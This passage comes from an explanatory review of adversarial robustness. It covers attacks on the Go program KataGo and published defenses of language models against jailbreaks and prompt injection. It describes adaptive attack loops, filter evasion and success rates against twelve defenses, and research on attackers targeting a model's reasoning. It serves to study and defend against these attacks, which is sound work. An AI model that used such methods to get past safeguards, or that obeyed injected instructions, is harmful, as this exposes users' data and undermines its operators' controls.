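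In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and the gift attack to its training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another adversary against the May 2024 network, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The new adversary builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56% of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. Fine-tuning took only 293 further GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor), less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped. Pelrine used the same approach to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

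Wu thinks each repair covers too few of the possible rings. An attacker needs only one kind that the network still gets wrong. A ring can be large or small, it can have an eye or not, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may also be in a race with another group, where the first to run out of liberties is captured. Wu lists about ten such features, some with more than two possibilities, and even ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well, but rings are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them.

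### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers had other priorities besides robustness and gave ring positions a tiny share of the training. Tseng and colleagues built a second defense that put robustness first. They began with KataGo's 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Continue training the victim, with 82% of its games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. The games against itself preserve its general strength. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
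2. Freeze the victim and continue training the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or the compute budget runs out.

Nobody has to compose positions by hand, so the procedure could in principle run for as long as the compute lasts.

Each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained against. With 16 visits or more, it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. It still rarely won every game, which is odd given how badly the adversaries play by normal standards.

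The researchers then trained a ninth adversary against the ninth victim, which was not trained against it in turn. The adversary won 59% of games with the victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much compute as the victim's, which includes the compute used to train the original adversary and the eight later ones that the victim had learned from.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they differed in where they built the ring and in the size and shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the same defense works against all nine attacks.

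The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their victims once those victims had 16 or more visits. But the ninth adversary beat all the earlier victims, including the victims from those three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries had become stuck refining a poor version of the attack. A researcher who stopped after round 8 might have wrongly reported that the defense worked.

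#### Attackers who had not seen the earlier rounds

The ninth adversary had the advantage of training against every earlier version of the victim. A real attacker would probably have access only to the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the final victim alone, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack.

The adversary also learned a new way to attack rings. It gets the victim to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. These connections are normally very safe because if one player moves into the gap, the other can fill the remaining space and keep the stones connected. At the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint, and the victim connects it, filling one of the ring's last liberties. The adversary then captures the whole ring. The victim could have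 escaped by capturing any of several loose stones nearby.

This adversary, trained with about 5% as much compute as the victim, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another new adversary, which started from the finished cyclic adversary and used 9% as much compute, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than a victim with 512, but the extra search does not explain their wins. Against their victims at 512 visits, these two and the gift adversary won between 13% and 29% of games with no search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

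The low win rates at 4,096 visits are harder to interpret. Both adversaries had stopped improving, so the defense may have made it much harder to find an attack that works against deep search. But the original adversary also made little progress against a searching KataGo for a long time before it suddenly improved, and the ninth adversary did find an attack on the final victim that works against deep search.

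That attack also won the ninth adversary 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though the adversary had not trained against that network. The network came from a separate training run that used different ring positions.

The nine rounds also made the victim slightly weaker, though it was still clearly superhuman. KataGo's original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final victim when each used 4,096 visits.

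### A different kind of network

Every strong program known to lose to the cyclic attack used a convolutional network, although two have private code and only probably did. At each layer, such a network processes each point on the board mainly using information from the points next to it. Wu had suggested that this encouraged KataGo to count a ring's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. KataGo also combines some information from the whole board within a layer, as Wu explained in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), but most of its processing is local.

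Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. It divides the board into squares of two points by two, and every layer can use information from the whole board to update each square. They kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and general training method, and trained the network from scratch on games it played against itself.

The resulting program was slower to train than a convolutional one, and weaker for the same amount of computation. By the paper's estimate, the program's rating at 32,768 visits is just below the highest ever recorded for a human, and at 65,536 visits it is above that record. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening that KataGo had learned to handle only after its developers added positions by hand.

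A fine-tuned version of the original adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. Without fine-tuning, the original adversary still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

The researchers also built a ring position by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

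Convolution is not a necessary cause of the weakness, since a network without it failed in the same way. Wu also blamed the shortage of rings in self-play, and that explanation remains possible because the transformer learned from the same kind of self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play too, because an opponent with the same habits and blind spots may never explore this part of the game, but they cannot exclude a more general problem with deep learning.

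A transformer with many more layers than this one's 16 might do better, but Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more would help, because the program also lost to the ring attack on 13-by-13 boards, where it has less to process. The transformer became more vulnerable as it trained and grew stronger, as did a small convolutional network they trained for comparison. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may be slightly more robust. Another team's network, which combines the two designs, also handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional one but still got some wrong.

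The transformer test is weak evidence of how much compute such an attack needs. Fine-tuning the adversary took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. With similar compute, an attacker could have trained an ordinary opponent about as strong as the transformer and won half the games.

### What the defenses achieved

None of the defended programs is human-robust. An amateur playing in the program's place could save the ring in almost every game by capturing the group inside it, and could beat the gift attack by not offering the gift.

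The defenses seem to have had more success in raising the compute needed to train an attack that survives deep search, though not beyond the reach of a research group. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. The three adversaries that still won at least a quarter of their games against defended convolutional networks at 65,536 visits took between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days, including the training of the earlier adversaries they were built from. The gift and bamboo-joint adversaries took only 1,865 and 1,401 GPU-days, but they stopped working when the victim searched deeply.

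Results on the search standard are also mixed. The defended programs used extra search effectively against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks, but they needed more of it to overcome the strongest cyclic attacks than they would have needed to overcome a copy of themselves.

Defending against a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, about 1% of the compute used to train the original KataGo network. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much. A defender with a large enough collection of attacks could probably train against all of them, but finding the attacks takes far more compute, and a defender has to find many of them while an attacker needs only one.

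### Training against a population

Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks with less compute, so that the victim can train against many more. Latent adversarial training might do this by having the attacker alter the activations inside the victim's network instead of searching for moves that cause the same confusion. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack, as Libratus did each night of its poker match. That changes the threat model, because the adversary no longer faces a fixed opponent.

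They also see promise in training against a population of different strategies. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, which trained in a league with three kinds of player. Main agents tried to beat everyone in the league. Main exploiters tried only to beat the current main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that the whole league had missed. The league also kept frozen copies of past players, so a main agent that forgot how to counter an old strategy would lose to it again and have to relearn how to beat it.

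Rock-paper-scissors shows why keeping old strategies helps. Suppose that a learner, instead of responding only to its latest opponent, keeps every strategy it has found, works out the best mix of them, and looks for a strategy that beats the mix:

1. It starts with rock. Paper beats rock, so it adds paper.
2. With rock and paper available, the best mix is always paper. Scissors beats paper, so it adds scissors.
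3. With all three, the best mix is one third each. Nothing beats that, so the search ends.

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general version of this procedure, called policy-space response oracles, which Tseng and colleagues name as a candidate for Go. There is some evidence that training against a population of opponents helps. In 2022, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave trained victims this way in two simple simulated contests. New adversaries then needed more training to beat them, and larger populations gave more protection.

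Go would be a much harder test. The nine-round defense was already somewhat like a league, because the victim kept training on games from all the earlier rounds. But it had a single line of adversaries, each continuing from the last, and they kept finding new kinds of ring. A league could run many exploiters from different starting points, which might find gift attacks and others nobody has thought of. It would also multiply the part of the procedure that takes the most compute. AlphaStar's record doesn't settle whether this would be worthwhile, because its rank above 99.8% of active human players measures average performance against people who mostly weren't looking for its weaknesses.

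### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have kept using the first defense. The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's training site mentions that training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still called the underlying problem "unsolved", because a large enough ring in the right surroundings will defeat the network. The network seems to need examples of nearly every variation, while people can usually grasp the idea from a few.

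KataGo's largest recent change came in mid-2026, when it released networks built on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play at about the same speed, "with fewer misreads in complicated fights". These networks should be harder to beat in ordinary games. The earlier transformer's losses give some reason to doubt that the new design alone removes the ring weakness, but that program was much weaker and was not trained on ring positions.

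As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against KataGo's transformer networks, or a defense of KataGo that has withstood a newly trained adversary. The headings of KataGo's release notes from spring 2025 to May 2026 list a new way of generating training data, better support for Mac computers and many bug fixes, but no new defense. The latest KataGo network with published results against an adversary trained to beat it is from May 2024.

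## Twelve published language-model defenses tested by attackers who adapt

The attacks on KataGo ended in finished games, so anyone could see who had won. Success against a language model is harder to judge, because it usually means getting a "harmful" answer, and that word has no exact definition. The attacker also has more options, since they can send any text, while a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn.

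Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in an email, web page or other material the model reads while working for someone else. If the model treats the instruction as a request from its user, it might send the outsider private files. Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks because a program can check whether the model sent the files.

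### Why text is harder to test than images

In research on image classifiers, the attacker may typically change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range of brightness. For a picture x with correct label y, the attacker's problem is

maximize loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with every |δ<sub>i</sub>| ≤ 8/255

Here f is the classifier, δ is the list of changes to the pixels, and the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right label. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which small change raises the loss fastest. The attacker makes that change, reduces any pixel change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Carlini and colleagues note that such changes can often reduce a classifier's accuracy from superhuman to the level of random guessing.

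Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks have no good equivalent for any part of this formula. The paper's original subtitle was *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, which the 2026 version changed to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

A language model's answer has no correct label to check it against, so someone has to judge whether it is harmful. There is also no natural limit on the input. Image attacks are limited to small pixel changes because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. But developers want a language model never to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so an attacker can write a long story or hold a conversation over many turns. Without a limit, some successes are trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker supplied.

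The calculation itself also works badly on text, which consists of separate word fragments with no small steps between them. GCG, the best-known method for adapting it to text, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, a total of 256,000 queries to adjust a string of 20 fragments.

Defenses are also harder to assess for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers can check whether a defense has reduced a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. A language model has no single task on which to measure lost usefulness, which matters because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

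Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the pixel limit was always artificial and researchers are now working on the real problem. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

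They mainly recommend that researchers who want to advance the science choose problems narrow enough to measure. The image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, but its exact definition helped researchers find out which defenses had failed.

### Four kinds of defense

A static attack is the same against every defense, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit each one. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that some researchers use "adaptive" to mean that the attacker knows how the defense works, while others mean that the attacker refines an attack through repeated tries.

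Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defenses against attackers who refined their attempts and in some cases also knew the defense. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. For most of the defenses, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested them on collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs run on small budgets.

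Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted material with special symbols and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. RPO uses an automated search to find wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Three other defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against MetaSecAlign. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent can send emails or make bookings.

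Four of the twelve defenses are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Each uses a separate model to check the main model's inputs or outputs and block anything that looks like an attack.

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails, the text probably contains instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the text it was reading rather than from the user.

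### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Score each one by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method for producing candidates, and start again.

The gradient version uses the network's weights to choose which word fragments to replace. Nasr and colleagues found this approach unreliable for text and used it against only one defense, RPO.

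In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model makes five attempts per session and sees the target's response and a score after each one. After 32 sessions on the same target, training adjusts the model toward the attacks that scored well. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense. Against Data Sentinel, its attacks all scored low at first, but it then found a few that partly worked and quickly improved on them. As with KataGo's cyclic adversary, a tester who stopped early would have thought the defense was working.

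The search version leaves the attacking model unchanged. The model rewrites earlier attempts, producing eight new candidates at a time, and a second model rates them from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied collection of the best ones and stops after at most 800 queries. The ratings let the search tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which it could not do if each result were just "failed".

In the human version, people do all four steps themselves.

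The table gives the highest success rate that Nasr and colleagues report in their main results for an automated attack on each defense.

| Defense | Kind | Meant to stop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Prompt injections | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Prompt injections | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
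| StruQ | Training | Prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injections | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injections | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injections | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injections | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Prompt injections | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret | Prompt injections | 95% |

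These rates come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. Automated judges make mistakes that an attacker can learn to exploit, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What the fixed tests missed

Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack on 80 scenarios, which allows a direct comparison with the search attack. The table shows results with two underlying models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

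| Defense | Gemini: fixed attack succeeds | Gemini: median queries for a successful search | Gemini: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack succeeds | GPT-5 Mini: search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13 | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 14 | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 14 | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 30 | 39% | 0% | 81% |
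| PromptGuard | 26% | 21 | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 46 | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 22 | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 20 | 58% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defense. A developer who used this attack to test a new defense on the model would have measured a 0% success rate whether or not the defense had any effect. Yet the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

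With Gemini, several defenses hardly reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack. MetaSecAlign alone reduced that attack's success rate to 5%, which partly explains why Spotlighting looks much better in combination with it, where the rate was 1%.

### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. In each challenge, an agent was doing a task for its user, and participants had to make it take a different action. They wrote text that the contest software inserted into something the agent would read. They could then watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and try again. A program decided whether the attack had worked, and human judges handled disputed cases.

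A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in word fragments, and the shortest attack on each challenge won $200. Anyone could take the prize from the current leader with a shorter attack, so people had a reason to keep looking for new approaches after the first success.

The contestants beat every challenge, including all the scenarios in which the fixed attack had failed. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

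At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them might try a scenario and the search ran only once. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Did the defenses still help?

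Some of these defenses eventually failed but still forced attackers to make more attempts. PIGuard raised the median number of queries for a successful search against Gemini from 13 to 46. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker needed roughly 28 times as many tries. The extra attempts could matter to a company that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests.

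But 46 queries is still very few for an automated attacker, and PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The contest rates are also a rough measure. Against another version of Gemini, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), perhaps because different people attempted the two challenges.

On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The choice of 80 scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though the search's results also vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat these combinations as well.

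Another reply is that the tests gave attackers too many advantages. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no firm limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all. They argue that nobody should call a defense secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. This is a reasonable standard for a defense whose developers claim it stops attacks, but it doesn't show how much protection a weaker defense gives against an attacker with less computing power.

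Knowledge of the defense helped. The search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without details of how MELON worked, and in 95% with them. Still, most attacks succeeded without such knowledge, and the human contestants had none.

The results also provide little evidence about defenses that limit what an agent can do. In a "plan-then-execute" system, the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. However, such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

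In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025), a programmer who has spent years explaining prompt injection to other developers, sees the study as a reason to design agents cautiously. He doubts that reliable defenses will arrive soon and recommends Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*. The rule lets an agent working without supervision do at most two of three things in one session: read untrusted material, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. An injected instruction can still fool the agent but can do less damage.

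### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield, a 2025 jailbreak defense, examines a model's activations instead of the text. It scores how strongly a prompt resembles a harmful request and how strongly it resembles a known kind of jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers had tried an adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and reported that it succeeded 0% of the time. They described the attack only briefly and did not release the code.

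Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested three attacks of their own against JBShield. The first only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and it succeeded at most 6.1% of the time because JBShield detected nearly every attempt. The second targeted the detector and reached 50%, and the third combined both aims and reached 53.4%. The combined attack lowered one of the detector's two scores and left the other high, which was enough to avoid detection because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high.

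The second attack's 50% success rate and the third's 53.4% both come to 47 successes out of 100 requests. The percentages differ because each rate leaves out requests for which the attack produced no candidate, so the second covers 94 requests and the third covers 88. Recalibrating JBShield did not stop the third attack, whose success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% across five calibration sizes.

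Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing. RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations line up with this direction at three layers and at the last five word fragments, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these numbers with typical values for harmless prompts and for openly harmful ones, which the model would normally refuse. A prompt that fits neither pattern is probably a disguised attack.

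RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, using a threshold that mistakenly flags about 5% of ordinary prompts. Derya and Sunar then designed new attacks on RTV with full knowledge of its measurements and threshold. The best one succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. To evade RTV, a prompt has to look harmless at the same layer where the attack has to suppress refusal, and these requirements conflict.

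This is better evidence than most of the twelve defenses had at first, but the 7% is still a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The same two researchers designed the defense and the attack, and they tested only one small model. Most runs reached the 600-step limit, but a higher limit might not have helped much, since the successful runs averaged only 181 steps.

PAIR, an older attack that produces natural-looking requests, is an easier way past the detector. RTV caught only 58% of PAIR's prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. Getting past the detector doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, but an attacker who tried PAIR first might never need the more demanding attack.

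### Other defenses from 2026

More developers now test against adaptive attackers, but a failed attack can be hard to interpret. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and found that leading defenses against prompt injection were still vulnerable. Ordinary training had worked poorly because a strong defense blocks nearly every attempt, leaving the attacker almost no successes to learn from. They changed the training so that the attacker kept exploring and learned more from its rare successes.

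*RAISED* (2026) presents a new defense and reports its developers' results with this attack. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker never succeeded and so learned nothing. The developers did not count these runs as evidence of robustness, which seems right because a better-trained attacker might have succeeded.

Training the defender and attacker together may avoid this problem, because the attacker starts against a defender it can sometimes beat. *CoER* (2026) does this and also keeps earlier attackers in training, much as AlphaStar's league did.

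In OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, the largest published effort of this kind, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against many defending models at once. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. An attacker trained against only one defender had tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. In scenarios from an earlier public contest, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human contestants had. People may therefore no longer be the strongest attackers, though they were in Nasr and colleagues' contest a year earlier.

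OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest, but these targeted older models, so this was a static test. It resisted only about 50% to 89%, depending on the set, of especially strong attacks and attacks in unfamiliar kinds of task that the researchers had kept out of its training.

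The 4% figure is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 had learned from the same attacker, GPT-Red. In the nine-round defense of KataGo, each new victim also beat the adversary it had trained against but usually lost to the next one. A harder test would continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure whether the attacker's success rate rises.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Google's models. Gemini models had nearly stopped failing in public contests, and attacks carried over from one contest succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker had to make the model take a particular action unrelated to its user's request. The action was usually harmless, so a model could not pass just by recognizing something dangerous. A program checked whether the model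 had taken exactly that action.

The most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon. Three weaker Gemini models attacked it and failed in all 100 scenarios when limited to 150 queries each. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full limit of 320. The other six models resisted only 1% to 10% of attacks at the full limit. Google had switched off its separate filters for these tests, so the rates are for the models alone, not the products people use.

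## Larger models and longer reasoning as a defense

Language models might become harder to attack as they become more capable, even if developers add no special defense. A more capable model understands more of what it reads, so it should be better at noticing an instruction planted in an email or a harmful request disguised as a story. A model that reasons before answering can also check a suspicious input against its instructions. There is some reason to doubt that these advantages will be enough, because even a huge amount of extra search did not stop the cyclic attack on the Go program KataGo.

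### The same model in many sizes

A fair test of whether size improves robustness needs models that differ in little besides size. In 2024, researchers at FAR.AI used Pythia, a family of ten open models trained on the same text. In their first results, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger.

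The latest version of the full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), came out in 2025 and adds the newer Qwen2.5 family. Most of the models were classifiers with a simple task, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker adds a short string to the text and succeeds if the model labeled the original correctly but mislabels the altered version, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

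Howe and colleagues used three attacks. The first tries random strings until one works. The second, GCG, uses the model's weights to improve a string step by step. The third, BEAST, builds a string one token at a time and doesn't need the weights.

Size alone was an unreliable defense. On movie reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million weights) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion). But on spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

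The trends became clearer with adversarial training. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that small models reached the same robustness with less compute overall. Needing fewer rounds still helps when finding attacks takes a lot of compute, as it did in the nine-round defense of KataGo.

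Larger models also coped better when the attack differed from the one used in training, which put a string at the end of the text. When the attacker placed the string a little earlier, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

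attack compute = k × (defense compute)<sup>s</sup>

In the settings studied, s was below 1, so the attacker benefits more than the defender if both double their compute. If s were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double the compute the attacker needs. But k was higher for larger models, so the same amount of defense compute gave more protection. If that continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates a long way from small classifiers, and it assumes that the defender has trained on the attack it will face.

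### Giving the model time to think

Another way to use more compute is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems and told the models to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

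The researchers separately varied how much reasoning they requested from the model and how much effort the attacker made. One attack filled the prompt with examples of the wrong behavior, and the researchers measured its effort by the length of the text. In another, a second AI model made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. A third attack used the model's weights to optimize the numbers that represent the text inside the network, which an ordinary user cannot do.

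Attacks with more examples succeeded more often, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The models had not been trained against these attacks. Longer reasoning also helped them resist instructions in a web page to output the word "COMPROMISED", and with enough reasoning, this attack stopped working in most settings.

An attack can fail because the model is unable to follow the attacker's instructions, so a low success rate does not always show robustness. The attack that asked for seven times the correct answer often failed for this reason when the model did very little reasoning. Its success rate rose with a little more reasoning, then fell as reasoning increased further.

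Longer reasoning did not help much with harmful requests. The attacking model could reword a request freely and usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think many of these successes came from unclear rules. For example, a model that refused to explain how to plagiarize without getting caught would describe how people had done so in the past. The automated grader counted this as a violation, but the researchers found nothing illegal in the answer. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't settle what the rule forbids when that is unclear.

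Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
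| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the average number of attempts an attacker needed but didn't stop the attacks. If every attempt at a given level has the same chance of success, the gap of 11.6 attempts between the lowest and highest levels is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The middle three levels are indistinguishable.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to fool. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops.

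#### When longer reasoning helps

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. They set the length of each model's reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. As that length rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The models' refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed.

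Reasoning can help a model respond safely to a harmful request when the harm is hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose purpose becomes clear only when the model puts several pieces of information together. In one test, the share of safe responses rose from 72% with low reasoning effort to 91% with medium effort, but only to 92% with high effort.

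If attackers can read the reasoning, a longer text gives them more chances to find something useful. Suppose each word fragment has a probability p of giving away a secret. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak in L fragments is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>

With p = 0.0001, the probability is about 1% for 100 fragments and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged one model by its reasoning alone, its robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. A password that appears in the reasoning is no longer secret, but a planted instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model then ignores it.

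Reasoning also can't recover information that the model never received correctly. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude classified altered images using descriptions written by a separate vision model. When the alterations could fool the vision model, more reasoning by Claude did not help.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether more reasoning makes models more robust. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a shopping test in which the environment steers the agent away from the best purchase, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. But in *Climbing the Hill* (2026), more reasoning only slightly reduced the success of prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model. This was probably a harder test than *CAVEAT* because the attacker had trained against Terra and two weaker models.

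### How well do capability scores predict robustness?

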